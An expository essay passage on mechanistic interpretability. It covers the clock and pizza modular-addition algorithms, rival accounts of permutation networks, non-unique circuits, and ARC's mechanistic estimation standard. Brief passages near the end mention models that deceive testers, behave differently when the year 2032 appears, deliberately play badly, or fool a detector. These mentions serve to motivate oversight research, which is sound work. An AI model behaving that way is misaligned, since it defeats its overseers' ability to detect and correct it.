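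For example, if the toy network's neurons affect the output only through the gap between the inputs, we can replace their activations in a run on 3 and 5 with those from a run on 9 and 7, which has the same gap, without changing the output. The output is still 5. If the neurons only indicated which number is larger, activations from a run on 1 and 9 would also leave the output at 5, since the second number is larger in both runs. That replacement instead gives (3 + 5 + 8)/2 = 8, so the second hypothesis fails.

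Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the method to a small language model that continues repeated sequences and to a model that checks whether parentheses balance. The method favors vague hypotheses, because a hypothesis that permits few replacements is hard to refute and one that permits none passes automatically. A good score therefore means little unless we also know how specific the hypothesis was.

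### Clocks and pizzas

The best places to try out these ideas are small mathematical tasks, which people understand completely. One is modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8 + 6 = 2 on a dial of twelve hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reported that they had fully reverse engineered small transformers trained on this task. ("Grokking" is what happens when a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.)

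In their account, the network places each number a on a circle at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p, p is the number at which sums wrap around to 0, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network multiplies the coordinates for a and b to get cos w(a + b) and sin w(a + b), which adds the two angles. It then gives each candidate answer c the score cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the correct sum. It does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

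Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks with p = 59 and found that some of them did something else. They called Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour dial, 8 and 6 lie at 240° and 180°, and their midpoint lies at 210°, inside the circle. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or two o'clock. This works for other pairs because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre. The score for a candidate c becomes

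|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Sum on a twelve-hour dial | Clock's score for the answer 2 | Pizza's score for the answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 1 | 0 |

When the inputs are directly opposite each other, like 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre of the dial, and the circle provides no information about the sum. Pizza networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

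The clock algorithm has to multiply its inputs together, which attention makes possible, while the pizza algorithm only needs absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they had fixed at a constant. The score for the correct answer barely depended on the difference between the inputs in the standard network, but clearly depended on it in the constant-attention network. When they cut the constant-attention network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, with the failures at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, it recovered to 91.4%. This is good evidence that the constant-attention network uses the pizza algorithm, because the clock algorithm gives no reason to expect failures at those differences.

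A measure of fit would have been much less informative. For each circle in the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the output scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. Someone who had tried only the clock formula might have been fairly satisfied with it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) generated artificial scores from the two algorithms and found that the terms of either formula explained 81% of the variance in the other's scores. It therefore measured how much more variance the pizza terms explained once the clock terms were included. They added 0.19 to the fraction of variance explained on artificial pizza data but at most 0.0012 on the study's trained networks, so those networks don't appear to use the pizza algorithm.

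Nanda and colleagues seem to have been right about their own networks, but a modest change in architecture produced a different algorithm. Even together, the two algorithms don't cover every network, since only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the pizza account was also incomplete, because Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input through the MLP block to confirm that it doubles the angle, but didn't explain how its neurons do this.

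Later papers describe the same networks in other ways. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a method for recovering a number from its remainders after several divisions. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes trained two-layer networks as taking a majority vote across frequencies. These accounts probably don't conflict with the older ones, because they are mostly about how the results from several circles combine, while clock and pizza differ in what happens within one circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) attributes that difference to whether the network multiplies the two embeddings or just adds them. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" depends on which of Marr's levels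 is meant and, even at the algorithmic level, on how detailed the description is.

### Two accounts of multiplying permutations

Research on a related task produced an outright conflict. There are 120 ways to reorder five objects, and doing one reordering after another is always equivalent to a single reordering. The network receives two reorderings and has to identify the equivalent one. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) explains that memorising isn't enough, because a network trained on a random 40% of the 14,400 pairs can get the other 8,640 right only by learning the rule.

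Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve this with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each reordering a so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the reorderings. Under their proposal, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

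Several kinds of evidence supported the explanation. Two representations, a one-dimensional one called "sign" and a four-dimensional one called "standard", accounted for almost all of the input embeddings and 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activations that corresponded to the product of the standard matrices raised the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Replacing the activations with the exact matrix entries reduced the loss by 70%.

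*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. It found that a typical neuron receives only a few distinct values from each input. For example, one neuron might test whether the combined reordering moves an object from a particular start to a particular finish. The first reordering moves the object from the start to some place j, numbered 1 to 5, and contributes 2j − 6 to the neuron's total. The second moves an object from some place i to the finish and contributes 6 − 2i. These cancel exactly when i = j, which is when the object arrives at the finish. If the neuron is active, the object must have ended up elsewhere. ReLU outputs zero when the total is negative, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of start and finish, are enough to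 identify the answer without multiplying matrices. Reorderings that give the same contribution form what mathematicians call a coset.

Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of both contributions left accuracy at 100%, because totals of zero stay zero, while reversing only one reduced it to 0%. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which should let the networks distinguish negative totals from zero. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they argued the matrix account doesn't predict. Apart from the one-dimensional sign representation, they found no evidence that the networks looked up or multiplied matrices.

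In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both groups had described the individual neurons correctly but had missed how the neurons fit together. In the standard representation, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors among themselves. Each neuron's weights are built from vectors in such a set. The neuron's input values are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and are the same for all reorderings that send a given vector to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had found. The new account also explains a puzzle from the first paper, which is why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The smallest set of vectors that the other representation shuffles has ten members instead of five, so a complete circuit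 needs at least 100 neurons instead of 25.

Wu and colleagues also identify specific gaps in the earlier evidence. Chughtai and colleagues had shown that the matrix product was present in the neurons but had not explained the step that computes it. Stander and colleagues' account required the contributions to cancel in the right cases, but many arrangements do that, including bad ones in which the contributions also nearly cancel in the wrong cases. Wu and colleagues repeated the coset interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could therefore have refuted the account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues also tried to derive guarantees of accuracy from their own explanation for the 100 networks they trained. They failed for about half, and claim to understand only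 the others.

### Many explanations of one network

In the permutation case, further work found an account that improved on both rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, argue that the tests themselves can't be relied on to single out one explanation. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A mechanistic explanation claims that a network runs a particular algorithm in a particular place.
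2. Researchers accept such a claim if it passes certain tests. Either they find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs and a consistent interpretation of its neurons, or they find an algorithm and a map with high interchange intervention accuracy.
3. For a single network and a single behaviour, many incompatible claims pass these tests perfectly.
4. So passing the tests doesn't establish which algorithm the network runs, or where.

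The evidence for the third premise comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. They also started from only two candidate algorithms and searched for ways to map them onto the network. They found 159 perfect maps in total, including at least one for each algorithm.

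Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

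These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network with spare capacity might contain that algorithm twice. It is harder to dismiss the finding that two different algorithms both passed. It is also unclear how far this applies to language models, where nobody can list all the circuits. But some published circuits do seem to include connections they don't need. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined circuits already described in the literature, and removing 20% of the connections from two of them made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

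### Matching any algorithm to any network

The result of an interchange test depends on the map, and almost any explanation can pass with a clever enough one. The copying explanation of the toy network scored 6.7% when its variable was mapped to the neurons. A researcher could instead map the variable to the third number in the stream divided by the first minus the second. For 3 and 5, the stream is (3, 5, 2), and the result is 2/(3 − 5) = −1. For 7 and 4, it is 3/(7 − 4) = 1. Except in ties, the result is 1 when the first number is larger and −1 when the second is, which is the variable in the copying explanation.

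To make the swap, the researcher replaces the base's −1 with the source's 1 and converts back. The third place becomes 1 × (3 − 5) = −2, and the output is (3 + 5 − 2)/2 = 3, as the copying algorithm predicts. The prediction holds for every base and source, so the score is now 100%. The network hasn't changed, but the division in the map computes which number is larger. No rotation of the stream could have produced this score. With a rotation, the source affects the output through a weighted sum of its two numbers and their gap, and no such sum (apart from zero) depends only on which number is larger.

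Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this problem is general. They showed that any algorithm for a task matches the network perfectly under some map, provided that the network solves the task and is big enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every output is reachable from some setting of each layer. These assumptions are all fairly mild for language models, although the researchers acknowledge settings where some of them fail.

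A map that exists might still be impossible to find, so the researchers tried to learn such maps. In one task, a three-layer network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that both pairs contained equal vectors or both contained unequal ones. With rotations, the interchange scores dropped in the third layer. Earlier studies had found the same pattern, which seemed to show where the network kept its intermediate results. With flexible non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. These maps also scored over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. One of the three algorithms tested stayed near 50% under every map, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too small.

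In the language-model experiments, the task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, where the right continuation is "Juana". Only the two larger Pythia models learned to do this. Non-linear maps still matched an algorithm for the task to models of every size, and did so perfectly when the models had random weights. A random network has not learned an algorithm for English sentences, so in those cases the map must have supplied it.

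### Interventions that use idle pathways

Simple maps can also mislead. Activation patching means replacing activations from one run with those from another, and interchange interventions are one form of it. Méloux and colleagues recount a dispute over "interpretability illusions", in which Makelov and colleagues warned that patching can activate dormant pathways, which play no part in the network's normal operation.

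For example, this could happen with two places in a stream that have nothing to do with how the network uses some property of the input. The first holds 1 or −1 depending on the property, but no later part of the network reads it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on every normal input. If we patch along the diagonal direction between them, with a base of (−1, 0) and a source of (1, 0), the patch has to add 1 to both places to match the source along the diagonal, and the stream becomes (0, 1). This moves information from a place that nothing reads into a place that is normally empty. The output changes as a result, which makes it look as though the diagonal carries the property to the output. Similarly, the division map put −2 in the third place of the toy network's stream, a place that is never negative in normal use.

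Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found by distributed alignment search still let people predict and manipulate a model's behaviour. This is a reasonable defence if the goal is to control the model, but it doesn't answer the objection that the explanations misdescribe what the model does without patching. One partial safeguard is to check whether the patched activations resemble any that the network produces by itself.

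### Which maps to allow

The natural reply to Sutter and colleagues is to restrict the maps, usually to rotations. One justification is that each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, so the next layer has direct access to a variable that lies along a direction but may have no access to one that must be extracted by division. However, several layers together can decode things that one layer can't, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a researcher who allows only rotations would miss. They call this a dilemma because nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers who study probes had the same argument for years, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, and they never resolved it.

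The experiments offer some support for rotations. As one Pythia model trained, the scores of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the sentence task, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may be learning part of the task.

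Another option is to require that a map work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on different names, it did badly. This check is useful and easy to run, but passing it can't be enough to show that an explanation matches the network's computation, because the division map for the toy network works for every pair of unequal numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough either. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the sparsest circuit still left several candidates, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

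Work from 2026 has not produced an agreed standard. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that strict causal abstraction is all-or-nothing, and suggests using distances between activations to handle explanations that are only partly right. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the field with neuroscience and proposes five principles for inferring mechanisms.

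Some ambiguity may always remain, and Méloux and colleagues ask how much this would matter. An auditor could use whichever surviving explanation was more convenient if they all made identical predictions, as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics do despite describing the world in different terms. The clock and the pizza both give the right sums, but they make different predictions about the network's scores. In a pizza network, the score for the correct answer shrinks when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of a circle, and an auditor who mistook it for a clock would not know to look there for errors.

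## Predicting a network's performance from its weights as a standard of understanding

Interchange interventions can mislead when the map between an algorithm and a network performs much of the computation itself, because the score doesn't penalize this. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, has a standard that does. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which presents a collection of very small trained networks as a challenge to the field, proposes that an explanation of a network is a mechanistic estimate of its loss. In practice, ARC mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related. To explain why a network is right 95% of the time, a researcher has to deduce a figure close to 95% from the network's weights.

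### Estimating without sampling

People normally measure accuracy by running a network on random inputs and counting the right answers. They assume the inputs they didn't try would give similar results. A mechanistic estimate must be derived from the network's structure, without that assumption.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, although a rough analysis of its weights had suggested an average output of 0. The estimate from sampling is 1. If the inputs are 20-bit strings, of which there are 1,048,576, the mechanistic estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the analysis so far connects the hundred inputs with the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, ARC expects there to be a short explanation of why, and the mechanistic estimate can rise to 1 only once someone supplies it.

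The rule also covers a network's parts. ARC's June 2026 description of its agenda gives the example of two neurons whose activations are correlated on 100 inputs. Researchers can't assume that the correlation holds on other inputs unless the weights provide a reason. They may still choose at random which cases to examine closely, as long as they draw no conclusions about the others. The rule is strict because ARC worries about networks that behave well whenever someone tests them. The rule isn't a full definition of "mechanistic", and ARC acknowledges that it doesn't have one.

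A mechanistic estimate can be poor. If a network has to choose among ten positions, someone could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights. ARC therefore grades estimates, for example by comparing their error with that of random sampling for the same amount of computation. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, sampling 10,000 random inputs typically gives a figure within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy, and using four times as many inputs halves the error.

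ARC's other standard is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how surprising a network's accuracy is to someone who has the explanation. An outcome with probability 1/2ⁿ carries n bits of surprise. ARC adds up the surprise of any unlikely results in the checks the explanation relies on and any surprise that remains about the accuracy given the explanation. It considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Roughly, training used k bits if only one in 2ᵏ random networks would perform as well.

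Under this standard, checking every case doesn't count as understanding a network. Someone could establish the accuracy of the toy network that returns the larger of two numbers by checking all 10,000 rows of its table. But if each row is treated as a coin toss between the two inputs, nearly every check adds one bit of surprise, for a total of nearly 10,000 bits. The fifteen weights, at 32 bits each, hold only 480 bits, so no training procedure could have used more than that to select them. Having the weights isn't enough either, because they don't make the accuracy less surprising until someone reasons from them. The standard therefore avoids a weakness of the plain compression account, which implies that anyone who downloads a model understands it. It also partly answers Lillicrap and Kording's worry about networks with no short description, because ARC allows a longer explanation for a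 network that took more bits to select.

### A network with ten weights

The networks in AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on the ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These are recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. The numbers are independent random draws from a bell curve centred on zero.

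The simplest one that ARC describes reads two numbers, x and y, so it only has to find the smaller. It has two neurons, A and B. ARC first rescales the neurons, which leaves the outputs unchanged, and they then compute:

- after reading x: A₁ = ReLU(x) and B₁ = ReLU(−x)
- after reading y: A₂ = ReLU(y − pA₁ + qB₁) and B₂ = ReLU(−y + rA₁ − sB₁)

Here p, q, r and s are positive numbers. A₂ then raises the score for the first position and lowers the score for the second, while B₂ does the reverse. ARC found that a network with p, q, r and s all equal to 1, and output weights of 1 and −1, always gives the right answer. For the inputs 3 and 5, A₁ is 3 and B₁ is 0, so A₂ is 2 and B₂ is 0. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

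The trained network is less tidy. Its p and s are at most 1, and its q and r are at least 1. ARC explains its accuracy in four steps:

1. Each ReLU switches on or off along straight lines, and these lines divide the plane of possible inputs into six regions. Within a region, the second position's score minus the first's equals ax − by, where a and b are positive. This difference should be positive when x is larger and negative when y is larger.
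2. Four of the regions lie entirely on one side of the line x = y. In each of them, comparing a with b is enough to show that the difference has the right sign everywhere.
3. The line x = y runs through the remaining two regions, where the network is always right only if a = b. In the trained network, a and b agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.
4. Errors therefore occur only in two thin wedges between the lines x = y and ax = by. Each wedge has an angle of about half of 1/2,048 radians. Since the inputs favour no direction, the error rate is the combined angle divided by the full circle, which is 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000.

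This is very close to the error rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The explanation also identifies the errors, which occur when the two numbers are almost equal, such as 1 and 1.0003.

The surprise comes almost entirely from the checks:

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights, and whether p, q, r and s are above or below 1 | 14 bits |
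| Which of a and b is larger in each of four regions | 4 bits |
| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of two regions | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The 4 bits may be unnecessary. When x is positive and only neuron A is active, for example, the difference in scores is proportional to px − y, so a can't be larger than b if p is at most 1, and ARC has already counted the bits for checking that p is at most 1. The other three comparisons follow similarly. A more careful count might therefore give 36 bits, which suggests treating any such total as an upper limit.

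ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that training used, because training probably had to make a and b nearly equal. ARC is "relatively comfortable" calling this a full understanding, but that is a judgement, since it didn't measure how many bits training used.

### Where the explanation runs out

Checking regions one by one works only for tiny networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC considers even a 32-weight network, which takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate, too deep for a purely brute-force explanation to be acceptable. It used approximate symmetries among the network's weights to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than it is about the smaller one. It also used the analysis to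 build an improved version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

The next network ARC studied in depth has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for features in its activations and decoded five neurons. The right-hand column gives their approximate values after the network reads 4, 9, 6 and 2.

| Neuron | What it approximately computes | Value |
|---|---|---|
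| 2 | The largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How much the latest number raised the maximum | 0 |
| 7 | The largest number so far, minus the latest | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 6 | The same, but ignoring the number one step back (6) | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 1 | The same, but ignoring the number two steps back (9) | 6 − 2 = 4 |

Neuron 1's value is 3 lower than neuron 7's, which means the ignored number was the largest and the second largest is 3 smaller. ARC deduced all of this from the weights, after rounding some of them to 0, 1 or −1. It then hand-built a 22-neuron network that computes the maximum with each of the ten positions left out in turn. This network is 99% accurate.

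ARC says that it has failed to understand the network, although this is a good result by the usual standards of interpretability. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained. ARC has not matched most of the trained neurons with neurons in the hand-built network, so the hand-built network shows a possible way to do the task but doesn't establish that the trained network does it that way. (The hand-built curve detectors in InceptionV1 were better evidence, because their responses closely resembled those of the original detectors.) ARC also hasn't tracked the errors from rounding, which matter more as the neurons get more complex. As a result, nobody can deduce from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3% rather than 90% or 99%.

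ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this accuracy with a method that matches sampling. A single estimate could be close by luck, so the method has to do well on average across many versions of the network. Researchers can make these versions with little computation by adding noise to the weights.

Several readers took up the challenge. One closely fitted the activations of four neurons with a formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another worked out much of how the network encodes positions. Both results add to the description of the network, but they relied partly on correlations observed in samples, which ARC's rule doesn't allow. Neither reader had produced a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy.

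A third reader reported a complete solution in a comment on Paul Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026). The reader's program gave an accuracy of 0.953019, exactly the figure that random sampling gave. The code is private, and the exact match is a reason for doubt, since random noise should make a sampled estimate differ slightly from an independent one. Both figures may have come from the same runs. In the same discussion, ARC's side described explaining the AlgZoo networks as a milestone it had not yet reached. By mid-November 2026, ARC had announced no solution on its blog.

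### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that a mechanistic method can always do about as well as sampling, a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. ARC states it in terms of an estimator, a procedure that receives a network's weights, an explanation, a question about the network, and a tolerance ε. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights an explanation not much longer than the weights, such that the estimator is mechanistic, takes about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network, and satisfies

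average of (estimate − true value)² ≤ ε² × average variance of the network's output,

where both averages are over randomly chosen questions. The right-hand side is the squared error one would expect from sampling 1/ε² inputs.

The questions are random so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer, as it could in an earlier version where the only question was the network's average output. A short explanation can't list the answers to an enormous number of questions, so it has to capture something general about the network. In principle, a question could also specify which neuron to switch off. The estimator would then have to answer the kind of what-if question that Woodward's account of explanation requires and that a table of outputs can't answer.

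ARC's argument for the principle starts with a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple analysis predicted 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The cause might be that several parts of the circuit share inputs, which correlates their outputs in a way the simple analysis missed. If an explanation identifies this correlation, the estimator needs no runs. Or it might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1, for no deeper reason. If the explanation shows that the other ninety bits don't matter, the estimator can get an exact answer by checking all 1,024 combinations.

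So far ARC has made this work mainly for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that takes the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the activations layer by layer, without running the network. For networks of fixed depth that are n neurons wide, it needs about n times less computation than sampling to achieve the same error. On untrained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much.

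These networks have no learned structure to explain. ARC regards them as the base case of something like a proof by induction, in which the next step is to update the estimate each time training changes the weights. It considers that step much harder. The algorithm leaves out most higher-order correlations, and training can make particular ones important. When ARC launched a public contest in 2026 to improve its algorithms for untrained networks, it said that its methods break down as networks get deeper and that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models".

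### Proofs and estimates

A stricter way to score an explanation is to use it to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. Understanding how the network works can make the proof shorter than the brute-force one, which runs the network on every input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. ARC, which supported the work, describes it in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

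A brute-force proof for the toy network takes 10,000 runs, one for each pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The compact proof has two cases. If the first number, a, is at least as large as the second, b, neuron 1 gives a − b, neuron 2 gives 0, and the output is (a + b + a − b)/2 = a. The other case is the same with the numbers swapped. The compact proof also covers fractions and numbers above 99. Compact proofs provide a test of understanding because a better explanation gives a shorter proof or a higher guaranteed accuracy. Wu and colleagues' account of permutation networks passed such a test for only about half of the networks.

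A proof, however, has to allow for the worst case. Suppose that an explanation leaves a hundred small errors, each of which could shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. Without more information about the errors, a proof must allow for a total shift of 1, while independent errors of this size would typically add up to about 0.1. An explanation of a large network would leave far more errors, and a guarantee could become worthless even though the explanation was mostly right. In its estimates, ARC can assume that the remaining errors are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. This makes the estimates more practical than proofs, but they can be wrong, for example if the errors all shift the score in the same direction.

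### Christiano's two bets

ARC responds to this danger with the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a calculation's result seems very unlikely under a reasonable rough analysis, there is a structural reason for it. So if a network's leftover errors did all push in one direction, someone could in principle discover why and add the reason to the explanation. The name comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers. ARC notes that he has asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true.

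Christiano thinks ARC's plan rests on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Examples include simulated billiard balls that gather on one side of the table and a search algorithm that succeeds 99% of the time when the analysis predicted 1%. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough to predict it approximately from the mechanism. A network with trillions of weights would be much more complicated, but not different in kind. He thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

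The second bet is that finding an explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour. People have both discovered and explained mathematical phenomena by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, finds more complicated behaviours, so perhaps a similar search could find explanations for them. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50-50.

The historical evidence seems much weaker for the second bet than for the first. The phenomena mathematicians noticed were simple enough to notice, which may have made them unusually easy to explain. An earlier ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, named this step as the main technical risk because there was no simple intuitive reason to expect it to be feasible.

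Cryptography provides a more specific reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody with limited computing power can learn anything from the code except what the program does. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, an explanation could exist but be impossible to find. ARC therefore plans to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In one version of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation alongside the network and takes about as long as training. That would roughly double the compute needed, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

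Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, there is a significant chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months. In its June description of its agenda, ARC admits that there isn't "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to estimation problems that depend on spotting structure. It says continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. That admission is hard to reconcile with the claim to have fully understood a network of ten weights, unless that network counts as trivial.

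### Explanations that nobody can read

Even if ARC succeeds, people may understand networks no better than before. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. People would see only the estimates that an algorithm computes from it. *AlgZoo* therefore describes ARC's approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

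A reader of *Returning to ARC* asked what this standard would mean for a chess program. The reply was that ARC's methods should predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games out. If the program sometimes played badly on purpose, its estimated chance of winning those games would fall. But no output would contain the word "trying", and the explanation wouldn't teach anyone the rules of chess.

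In Erasmus and colleagues' terms, this would be an explanation without understanding. It also fails de Regt's test, since nobody could foresee a network's behaviour without doing the calculation. In that respect the estimator resembles the oracle that predicts every observation. However, ARC expects it to be more useful than a table of outputs, because it should help people find inputs on which the network fails and changes that would make failure less likely. ARC wants to predict and prevent dangerous behaviour, and it doubts that people could fully understand a large network, so it accepts that its explanations may be unreadable.

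A person can both follow the explanation of the ten-weight network and use it to calculate the error rate. The explanation's success is therefore little evidence of whether people could follow one that met ARC's standard for a large model.

### Failures too rare to affect the average

A network's average loss may barely reflect the behaviour that matters most. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Training may contain extremely few inputs that suggest this date, so the behaviour would hardly affect the average loss. Even an estimate of that loss accurate to 1 part in 13,000 could miss a failure that happens once in a million inputs and becomes common later.

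ARC's reply is to estimate the probability of the failure directly. Suppose an alarm sounds only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. Measuring how often the alarm sounds by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results. On untrained networks, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated, to within 30%, probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to detect with similar computation. It hasn't achieved this on trained language models. In experiments by Hilton's team on transformers with one to four layers, sophisticated black-box methods, which don't analyse the internals, still did better than methods that do.

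The matching sampling principle covers questions chosen at random, but an auditor doesn't choose questions at random. ARC limits its claim to questions that nobody has selected adversarially. Another gap is that someone has to define failure precisely enough to calculate its probability. ARC often imagines using a detector built from other AI models, but a model smarter than the detector might fool it. A proposal called mechanistic anomaly detection would flag cases where a good result happened for the wrong reasons, but ARC has mostly set it aside for now.

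### Inputs with no simple distribution

AlgZoo's inputs come from a normal distribution, which has a known formula, but no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC agrees that nobody could deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. Someone has to measure that, which seems to bring back the reliance on samples that the standard was supposed to avoid.

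ARC replies that samples are acceptable evidence about the world but not about the model. Training has optimised the model to look good to people and may have produced one that deceives them, but nothing has optimised the world this way. Researchers could therefore learn the distribution of inputs from samples, then analyse mechanistically what the model does with them. The argument is weakest for prompts written to make a model misbehave, because the people writing them are also looking for the model's weaknesses.

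In simple cases this combination is more accurate than sampling alone. Suppose that a network's inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre that is 0 but unknown to the researcher, and that the network fails when its input exceeds 3, which happens about 0.13% of the time. With 10,000 samples, the researcher could count the failures, or estimate the centre and calculate the failure rate from the formula for the curve. The expected squared error of the calculation is roughly 70 times smaller, because every sample helps to estimate the centre, whereas only about 13 samples are failures. This advantage depends on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. If extreme inputs were more common than the formula implies, the calculated rate would be too low, and more samples wouldn't correct it.

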